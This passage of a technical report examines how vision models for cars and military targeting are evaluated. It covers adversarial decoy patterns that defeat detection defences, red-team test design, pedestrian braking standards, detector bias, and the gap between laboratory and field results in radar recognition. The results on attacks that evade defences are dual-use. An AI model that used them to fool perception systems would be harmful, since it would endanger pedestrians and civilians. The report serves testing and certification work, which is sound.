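| Ordinary umbrella | not tested | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

After the attackers adapted their pattern, PercepGuard missed nearly every attack. VOGUES still caught about half, but it raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the adapted attack, so its alarms would be of little use on a rainy day. Adapting the pattern reduced its effectiveness only slightly, and on one model increased it. VOGUES was designed to protect trackers that follow several objects at once. The team had to modify it for a single object and train their own copy of one part, so the original might do somewhat better. The PercepGuard result is stronger evidence because the team used its published model.

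In a sound test, the red team has the details of the defence and time to use them. The test should also include attackers with less knowledge, because a defence that fails against an expert insider may still stop most real opponents. The test report should give the worst result at each level of attacker knowledge, with the number of attempts and the budget used to get it.

Developers will train on the decoys they know about, so the tester has to withhold some, and these should be whole families. Fifty photographs of zebra-striped trucks with stripes of different widths are one family, and a model trained on forty of them will probably recognise the other ten. It is better to give the developer the striped trucks and withhold trucks painted with swirls. For mannequins, the tester might provide standing figures and withhold seated ones and ones under nets. As with the held-out sites in the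 previous section, nobody should use the withheld families to set a threshold.

Once the developer sees the results, a hidden family of patterns is no longer hidden, so testing has to proceed in rounds. The red team attacks, the developer retrains, and the red team attacks the new version with new material. Each round should also repeat the earlier attacks, in case a fix for swirls has made the model worse on stripes. If the red team's best attack is as successful in the fourth round as in the first, retraining has only taught the model about particular patterns. The certifier also learns how long a fix lasts, and can set an expiry date on the approval if opponents change their paint every few weeks.

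Each round also needs controls: the plain target, the same target with a random pattern, and harmless objects that look similar. If VOGUES had not been tested with an ordinary umbrella as a control, it would have seemed to catch half of all adapted attacks with a false alarm rate under 4%.

### GARD and SABER

The US defence research agency DARPA has funded two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was announced in 2019 and produced public tools for comparing attacks and defences. They include Armory, a software platform for running these comparisons under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in ordinary surroundings. Shared tools make it harder for a developer to claim success against a weak attack, but a public set of patches can't serve as a hidden test.

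The second programme, DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses military equipment in use. According to its official description, *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and the risks to deployed systems remain "largely unknown". The programme is meant to build a red team that can test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic settings. It covers systems that could enter service within one to three years.

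DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month, four-stage programme with a series of exercises instead of one-off checks. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports that three quarters of the time will go to building the red team and its technology and running assessments. Two rules in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) match the needs described above. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, such as camera and lidar on the ground vehicle or camera and thermal imaging on the drone. DARPA will also give the team different amounts of information about the systems to measure how much access matters.

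SABER has so far contributed this test design. DARPA's descriptions contain no attack success rates or detection results. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the two years of work will probably run into 2027. The programme was set up to measure cases like the striped trucks, which appeared before it had published any comparable figures.

### Rejecting decoys and missing people

A developer whose model falls for mannequins may add a filter that rejects people who look fake. The filter has to set a threshold somewhere, and some real people will fall on the wrong side of it. If the detector finds a share r of real people and the filter then rejects a share f of those, the recall of the whole system is

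r × (1 − f).

Suppose a detector finds 95% of people. Adding a mild filter that removes 90% of mannequins and 2% of real people lowers recall to about 93%. Using a stricter filter instead, which removes 98% of mannequins and 10% of real people, lowers recall to 85.5%. On a street where the detector finds 10,000 people for every mannequin, the mild filter would discard 200 people for each mannequin it might remove, and the strict one would discard 1,000.

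A decoy filter is most likely to discard real people who resemble a mannequin, such as someone waiting motionless at a kerb or sitting in a parked truck. A filter that looks for movement may reject an injured person lying still, and one that looks for body heat may reject someone in thick winter clothing. If the test set contains only people walking in the open, the measured rate of rejecting real people will be much lower than the true rate.

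Training against adversarial patterns can have a similar drawback. On motion-blurred images of cars without adversarial patches, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary fine-tuned detector. ARMOR's scores also varied widely, so it probably missed many more cars than the ordinary detector did.

For a road vehicle, there is seldom a good reason to risk missing real people in order to reject decoys. Braking for a mannequin delays the car by a few seconds, and the car can treat a "possible decoy" as a person. The case for rejecting decoys is stronger for a weapon, but if its operator relies on the model to show who is near a target, anyone the filter removes may also disappear from the operator's display. The system should keep such detections visible and mark them as doubtful. Whenever a developer reports the share of decoys rejected, the certifier should ask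 for the share of real people missed at the same threshold, with a separate figure for people who are still, seated or partly hidden.

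## Measuring the errors that fall on people

Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that a model labels correctly, is a poor measure of harm because the most dangerous errors often involve only a few of the objects. Suppose a drone's model classifies vehicles on a road used by 10,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones. It correctly labels 95% of the military vehicles (its recall) and wrongly labels 1% of the civilian ones as military. On average, it will label 9.5 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones as military. Its accuracy is 99%, but its precision, the share of its military labels that are correct, is 9.5/109.5, or about 9%. A model that labeled every vehicle civilian would be 99.9% accurate on the same road.

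### Why precision changes from place to place

Let r be the recall, f the share of civilian vehicles that the model wrongly reports, and c the number of civilian vehicles for every military one. Then

precision = r / (r + f·c).

The model determines r and f, but c depends on the place. The table applies the same model to four sets of vehicles.

| Where | Civilian | Military | Right reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
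|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Supply road with little other traffic | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| Main road | 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| City | 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A developer could truthfully advertise 99% precision on the balanced test set, even though 99% of the model's reports in the city would be wrong. Confidence scores calibrated on the balanced set would also be much too high on the main road. The table assumes that r and f stay the same everywhere, but a city has kinds of civilian vehicle that the model has never seen.

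By the same formula, for 99% of its reports on the main road to be right, the model would have to wrongly report no more than about one civilian vehicle in 100,000, a thousandth of its current rate.

Even when a human checks the model's reports, more than half of the approved targets can be civilian. Ukrainian drones have struck trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, and RFE/RL describes a reported attack sequence in which an operator selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone then strikes it. Suppose the operator approves 90% of the right reports and only 10% of the wrong ones. On the main road, the approved targets would then be about 8.6 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. The operator may also do worse, because they see the same blurred image the model processed and already know how the model classified it.

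### Night tests with reflective clothing

For a car, the worst errors are failures to detect people, and averages can hide those too. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

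In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025), two of the institute's researchers, tested whether conspicuous clothing and street lighting help. They drove three small SUVs from 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers because they show the movements of a walking person. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level US highway authorities recommend.

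The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53. The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the mannequin, where anything below 100% means a collision.

| Clothing and light | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
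| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

With the street lights on, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black but not for one in the reflective jacket, so wearing the jacket would have put a pedestrian in more danger from that car. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person. This concerns them because road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on bright fluorescent material, which the study did not test.

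The 59% depends on the choice of cars and clothes, and the team made at most three runs in each condition, stopping early when a car clearly responded or clearly didn't. It therefore doesn't estimate how often such cars would hit real pedestrians. Still, the difference between the cars is too large for the stopping rule to explain. All three cars relied on cameras, and two also had radar. The Subaru's results show that equipment already on sale in 2023 could pass nearly all of these tests.

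Kidd and Spivey also criticise the standard mannequins, which testing organisations specify closely so that they look like people to every kind of sensor. This close specification may encourage developers to design for the mannequin, so Kidd and Spivey recommend varying its clothes.

### The US standard for pedestrian braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require every new car and light truck in the United States to brake automatically for pedestrians. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued it in May 2024. To comply, a vehicle must not touch the test mannequin in the tests listed below, which come from the official online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

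| What the mannequin does | Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Steps out from behind parked cars | Child | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Stands with its back to the car | Adult | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walks along the road, away from the car | Adult | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

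Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The standard is demanding in some respects, since a car that slows from 60 km/h to 5 km/h before touching the mannequin still fails, but the conditions are narrow. "Dark" means at most 0.2 lux and "day" at least 2,000, so there are no tests at dusk or under street lights, where the Honda and Mazda behaved so differently depending on clothing. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and the dark tests don't include the child mannequin.

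The standard applies to vehicles made from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that small manufacturers would have until September 2032. Despite that headline, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

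The carmakers want more than a delay, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says that the group considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. The objection that the report describes in detail is about stopping for other vehicles at up to 100 km/h, not detecting pedestrians in the dark.

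NHTSA has also delayed the start of pedestrian tests in its published safety ratings by one model year, from 2026 to 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

### Which people detectors miss

Track tests use one or two mannequins, so they reveal little about how detection differs between people. Researchers study this by running detectors on photographs of real streets and comparing the miss rates for different groups. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the people in 8,311 images by age and gender, then tested eight published detectors on the images. One American dataset already had labels for skin tone. The table gives the average miss rates.

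| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults. The miss rate for adults and children together barely reflects this, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. That combined rate was about 24.3%, half a percentage point above the rate for adults alone.

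Researchers usually express such a gap as one rate minus the other, but this can mislead when detectors differ in quality. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, a gap of 21 points. PRNet, the worst detector, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points. PRNet is fairer by this measure, although it missed more than twice as many children. A certifier therefore needs both rates as well as the difference.

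Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children partly because children appear smaller in the image. Feifel and colleagues give a height of 190 pixels for a 1.7-metre adult 22 metres away. At that distance, a 1.1-metre child would be about 123 pixels tall, the same as an adult 34 metres away. If size is the whole explanation, the remedy may be a sharper camera or a lower speed instead of more training images of children. The risk to a child is no smaller if size explains the misses, because the car still needs the same distance to stop.

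Miss rates on a street would be higher than these, because the team left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. The night figures for children are uncertain because they come from only 71 children, which gives a margin of about 11 points either way for a single detector. But the gap between children and adults at night is too large for that margin to explain.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference, although all four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, three of them by a statistically significant margin. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), found lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. Li and colleagues' night percentages imply a sample of about 119 dark-skinned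 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Someone approving a car for night use could not rely on either result and would need a larger test with that car's own camera.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how posture affects whether detectors miss pedestrians. They ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, with 17 joints marked on each person. At a decision threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. The rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together and arms straight. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back, and people crossing the road are usually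 seen from the side.

Obstacles raised the miss rate most when they hid a hip, knee or ankle. The average increase was 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 5 for part of the face. A parked car hides the lower half of a person stepping out from behind it. A tester cannot add these figures together, because someone whose ankle is hidden often has a hidden knee too.

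The gaps also depend on the threshold. One detector, F2DNet, missed people with their legs together 2.9 percentage points more often at a threshold of 0.25, and 10.8 points more often at 0.75. Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms can therefore increase the miss rate more for one group than for another. Extra training can shift the errors. After the team trained a small general-purpose detector on pedestrian images, the leg-position gap at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

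Some groups barely appear in the data. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few datasets distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians, and adds more than 28,000 labelled images in nine categories of mobility aid. Without such labels, nobody can calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users, even from a test set with hundreds of them.

A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests the later decision of whether to yield to a pedestrian, in which language models can reproduce human drivers' racial and gender biases. A certifier has to test that decision separately from the detector.

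### What a sensor can show about protected people

The laws of war protect people according to who they are and what they are doing, but a weapon's sensor records only how they look from one position. Training the weapon's model on more photographs cannot solve this problem.

| Protected status | What a sensor may show | What it often can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Medical staff, vehicles and buildings | A red cross or another protective emblem | Whether an unmarked building is a clinic |
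| Civilian | Ordinary clothes, no visible weapon | Whether the person is taking part in the fighting |
| Wounded | A stretcher, bandages, a body lying still | Whether the person can still fight |
| Surrendering | Raised hands, a white flag | What the person intends, if they have no way to signal it |

The emblem is the easiest sign of protected status to detect, but detection depends on the sensor. A camera can detect a red cross on an ambulance roof if the paint is clean and faces the drone. A thermal camera may not if the paint is as warm as the metal around it, and radar does not detect colour. The emblem only announces protection, so a clinic that has lost its sign is still protected. A model can use an emblem as a reason to hold fire, but the absence of an emblem is not evidence that an attack would be lawful.

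For the other categories, the limit may lie in the image itself. Suppose 100 adults in a district each carry a long, thin object and look identical at the resolution of a drone's camera. Thirty are fighters with rifles and 70 are farmers with tools. Any model has to give all 100 the same score. If it reports them as fighters, 70% of its reports are wrong, and if it doesn't, it misses all 30 fighters. A sharper camera might distinguish a rifle from a hoe, but distinguishing a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals takes context, such as hours of observation or knowledge of the area.

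People who label test data usually have only the image, so if they label everyone in plain clothes a civilian, the test measures how well the model recognises plain clothes. To measure errors about who is a civilian, testers need people whose roles they know, such as actors in a field trial, including some whose roles do not match their appearance.

### Whether better recognition would reduce civilian harm

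In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, called on governments to restrict weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It wants a ban on those that target people or whose effects are too unpredictable. The rest would be used only against objects that are military by nature, in situations without civilians, with limits on area and duration and a human able to intervene. The ICRC argues that judgements about who may be attacked depend on context. It also argues that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is ethically unacceptable, an objection that better test scores would not answer.

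Others expect better recognition to save civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that a machine could eventually behave better than soldiers because it feels no fear or anger and can hold fire when unsure instead of protecting itself. At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government argued that automated identification could make commanders more aware of civilians and attacks more accurate.

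If developers cut the model's false alarm rate on the main road from 1% to 0.1%, the number of wrong reports falls from 100 to 10. The better model spares some civilians if people would have attacked vehicles on that road without it and made more errors.

But total harm also depends on the number of attacks, and the same technology can make attacks cheaper. The Hornet drones that Ukraine uses cost $6,000 each, according to RFE/RL, and their automation could let one operator supervise several at once. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks, and 10% hit civilians by mistake. If better recognition cuts that share to 5% but the army now makes 300 attacks, the number of mistaken attacks rises from 10 to 15. Testing the model alone can't show whether total harm rises or falls. That would require comparing civilian deaths as well as error rates in similar places with and without the model.

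A model that can only stop an attack, for instance by warning the operator of an emblem or a child near the target, is easier to justify. Its false alarms lead to missed military opportunities. When it fails to warn, civilians are no worse off than they would be without it, provided the operator does not take the lack of a warning as proof that nobody is there. This assumption needs to be tested with real operators.

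### What a test report should contain

A certifier needs the model's recall for people, measured at the threshold the system will use and broken down by posture, clothing, age, light and occlusion. Each figure should come with the number of people it was calculated from. Some combinations need their own rows, because separate rows for children and for night don't give the recall for children at night.

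The tester should report the worst group's recall beside the average, but should name the groups before the test. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance. If 20 groups of 100 people all have a true miss rate of 5%, there is about a 73% chance that at least one will show a miss rate of 9% or more. The tester should therefore repeat the test for the worst group with new people before the developer retrains the model or the certifier refuses approval.

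False alarms need to be measured differently. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that researchers can't sort false detections by group when there is no person in the box. There is also no natural total to divide by, since a detector could place a false box almost anywhere in an empty street. The practical measure is the number of false alarms per hour of driving, or per square kilometre for a drone searching an area.

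FMVSS 127 has two tests for false braking, in which the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked cars, but it does not set an hourly rate of false braking. *NHTSA*, a report on the proposed delay in the trucking magazine Land Line, mentions other causes that truckers have described, including the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a bend. It also reports 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. An hourly rate would cover false braking from any cause. Even one false stop in 10,000 hours would mean 100 a day in a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day.

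Many of a weapon's false alarms involve real people or vehicles that the model mistakes for targets, and testers can break these errors down by group. They should report how often the model labels farmers, ambulances or school buses as targets, along with the total number of false alarms per hour and the traffic at the time. A model that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets produces 30 false alarms an hour on a road that carries 3,000 civilian vehicles an hour, and 300 on a road ten times as busy.

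## Why laboratory scores do not carry over to the field

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental missile-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to recognise one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

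The published account leaves out the type of sensor, the kind of model, the number of images and the score under ideal conditions, so readers can't tell how far the accuracy fell. It is also unclear whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or wrong labels. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the angle may not be the only cause. HotHardware's retelling, *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, changed the weapon to a surface-to-air missile, and Military Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", though Defense One mentions no field trial.

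Experiments on radar images of vehicles provide better evidence about causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time.

### A steeper viewing angle

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect of viewing angle alone. The images came from a dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced to replace MSTAR, the standard radar dataset from the 1990s. Shaya trained a modern network on images from one depression angle (how far the radar looks down from the horizontal) and tested it at the others. Every network had the same number of training images. The table gives the percentage of vehicles each network identified correctly. Random guessing would give 2.5%.

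| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

The networks scored 83 to 89% on new images taken from the angle used in training. A change of angle alone can therefore reduce accuracy to 22.4%, which is close to the 25% Simpson described only by coincidence.

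Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help. A network trained only at 30° got 71.0% right at 45°, but one trained on images split between 15° and 30° got 63.9%. Shaya did not test whether more images in total would help.

Filling only some of the gaps in the training data lowered accuracy on the rest. In another test, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten types at 15° only. At 60°, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The network labelled 89.5% of these images as one of the 30 types, whereas random guessing would do so 75% of the time. It seems to have learned to treat a steep view as a sign of those 30 types.

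The overall score would not show this. The network identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so its average at 60°, with every type weighted equally, was about 54%, more than double the earlier 22.4%. An army that collects steep views of missile launchers but not of civilian lorries could see a similar improvement in its overall score while its model mislabels more lorries as launchers.

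### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

On MSTAR, networks now identify ten types of military vehicle with about 99% accuracy. In the standard test, the training images are taken at a depression angle of 17° and the test images at 15°. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that both sets show the same vehicles in the same places. A network can therefore score well by recognising the grass around a vehicle.

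Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks do this. They divided each image into the target (T), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter around them (C), and replaced different combinations of these regions with noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions remain. The contribution of the clutter is then its Shapley value, which averages what the clutter adds over every order in which the regions could be restored:

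φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

In eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98%, clutter supplied 27 to 50% of the total contribution, though these shares depend partly on the noise used to replace the regions. The most accurate network relied on clutter the most, with 50% coming from clutter and only 27% from the vehicle.

The MSTAR vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. Li and colleagues found that each vehicle type had its own typical ratio of target to clutter brightness, and that this ratio was similar in the training and test images. When they evened out the ratio across types, the networks relied less on clutter, though the larger networks still used its texture.

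Shaya covered the vehicles completely. The table compares networks trained and tested on whole images, on images with a blank square over the vehicle, and on images that were blank except for a square around the vehicle. On MSTAR, the square was 96 pixels wide when it hid the vehicle and 64 pixels wide when it showed only the vehicle.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Random guess |
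|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scenes used in training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% result shows that vehicle type in MSTAR can be predicted from the background. It doesn't show that a network trained on whole images depends on the background, because the network that scored 73.3% used images without vehicles. The results in new scenes are better evidence of that dependence, since removing the surroundings raised accuracy by eight points.

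Background explains only part of the drop in accuracy in new scenes. With the surroundings removed, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some ground remained, because the square that was kept was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45. The vehicle's own image also changes with the ground, because radar waves bounce between the two. Training a network to ignore the background would probably still leave most of the drop.

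### Simulated training images

Collecting radar images requires flying a radar over each vehicle at many angles, so developers often simulate the images instead. The US Air Force Research Laboratory made SAMPLE, the dataset behind the Rainey study described earlier, to learn what simulation leaves out. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains how its makers matched each simulated image to a measured one. They used photographs and notes from the original flights to position the doors, hatches and equipment on each computer model correctly, because details that small affect the image when the radar's wavelength is only about 3 cm.

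The simulated images leave out the rocks, plants and slopes of real ground and the dents and dirt on real vehicles. The makers of the simulated images found that a network trained only on them did much worse on measured images.

Other researchers later found training methods that seemed to close most of this gap. Camus and colleagues list ten, the best of which averaged 91% on SAMPLE's measured images. But SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which is impossible in the field because it requires knowing what the vehicle is. When Camus and colleagues undid the shift and added tanks and infantry vehicles whose equipment differed from that in the computer models, the best average fell to 49%. Randomly shifting the training images, so that the network relied less on position, raised the best average to 66%.

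Simulation has improved since then. In 2022, Camus and colleagues reached 75% accuracy on MSTAR with computer models taken from the internet and no measured training images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 88% with two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% with one simulator and 30 versions of the ground under each vehicle. Ignoring the variation in the ground could lower accuracy by more than four points. These are large gains, but at 88% the model still misidentifies about one vehicle in eight, and the developers had simulated the same radar that took the test images.

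### Near-copies in the test set

A test is too easy if it contains near-copies of the training data, a fault called data leakage. This is likely with video. A car that travels at 30 km/h and records ten frames a second moves only 0.8 metres between frames, so the same pedestrian appears in dozens of them. If a developer puts a random fifth of the frames in the test set, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²). A detector can then score well by memorising that pedestrian.

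Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are also nearly identical. Shaya warns against splitting such images at random between training and test sets, but the study uses the official ATRNet-STAR split with all scenes mixed, which is random. The scores of 90.8% for whole images and 63.3% for images without the vehicle are therefore probably both too high.

Camus and colleagues measured how testing on a vehicle that was also in the training set affects accuracy. The MSTAR dataset contains three T-72 tanks with slightly different equipment. The team trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and the other vehicle types. On average, it recognised that tank in 93% of test images, but the other two in only 72%. For the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, the figures were 80% and 68%. The experiment covers only two types, but these are large drops for switching to another vehicle of the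 same type, on a dataset where researchers report 99% accuracy.

### Missing conditions and overused tests

Some conditions are missing from datasets because recording them is expensive or dangerous, or because nobody needed them before. Defense One notes that armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints. The SAMPLE dataset covers only directions between 10 and 80° around the vehicle, so it has no images from directly in front, behind or beside it. Camus and colleagues suggest that these views may be the hardest. The crashes with mannequins in reflective clothing showed that road tests have similar gaps.

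Categories with few images, such as children in the pedestrian tests, barely affect the average score. In Shaya's test on new scenes, woodland made up 5% of the images, and the network got 80% of those wrong. If it had got them all wrong, the overall score would have fallen by only about one point.

Reusing a public test set also inflates scores. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and their developers test them on the 539 measured images in SAMPLE's test set. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 93% by chance. A developer who picks that model after the test and publishes its score overstates its accuracy by about three points.

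The fall from 91 to 49% on SAMPLE is far too large to be explained by luck of this kind. More likely, researchers kept the methods that suited SAMPLE's features, such as its perfectly aligned vehicles. Part of the rise from 75 to 88% on MSTAR could have the same cause, because the team used the same public test images throughout. Measuring how much would require a newly collected test set. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which describes a recognition method, calls MSTAR insufficient for judging current algorithms because so many have reached peak scores on it.

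### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Developers often try to prepare a model for the field by training it on artificial noise, blur or weather. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested whether the resulting robustness carries over to natural changes, such as new photographs from other sources. Across 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions, that robustness often carried over little or not at all. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in performance between original and changed images. This agrees with the earlier finding that synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog.

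A year later, OpenAI tested that exception on a larger scale with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP reduced the accuracy gap between standard and natural test images by up to 75%. If an older model's accuracy fell from 80% on the standard images to 40% on the natural ones, a CLIP model that also started at 80% might fall only to 70%.

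Research from 2025 and 2026 on large pretrained models gives a mixed picture:

- *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP models tended to drop in the rankings when the images contained noise, compared with similar networks trained on labelled images. Changing the constants that rescale the input pixels made them more robust.
- *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP that developers had hardened against adversarial changes. On natural variations, they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.
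- *CLIMP* (2026) changed the network's design and beat a CLIP model with 167 times as much training data on one set of unfamiliar objects. Its average accuracy over five difficult image sets was still only 35.2%.
- *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts a model while it is in use. The method's benefits extended from synthetic corruptions to four natural image sets, where it beat its strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

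Pretraining on varied data therefore still looks more promising than hardening a model against artificial changes, though the gains from newer methods are small. These studies mainly tested how well models label whole photographs, not how often a detector on a street misses objects or raises false alarms.

Shaya tested the same idea on radar with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it was four to six points more accurate than the network pretrained on photographs, so it had learned even more from the background. In new scenes, its accuracy was only 16.8%. The test covers one pretrained model and one fine-tuning method, but it gives a certifier no reason to relax requirements for a model because of its pretraining.

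### Ranking models and certifying them

Absolute scores may not matter much if the best model in the laboratory is also the best in the field. The SAMPLE experiments can be used to check this, because Camus and colleagues ran the same ten training methods under different conditions. The table gives the average accuracy for four of these methods. Adversarial training adds small changes to each image designed to mislead the network, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

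| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Harder SAMPLE test | Different simulated training images, MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, dropout and softened labels | 91% | 48% | 20% |
| Noise, dropout and blended images | 90% | 49% | 21% |
| Adversarial training alone | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| None of these | 64% | 34% | 24% |

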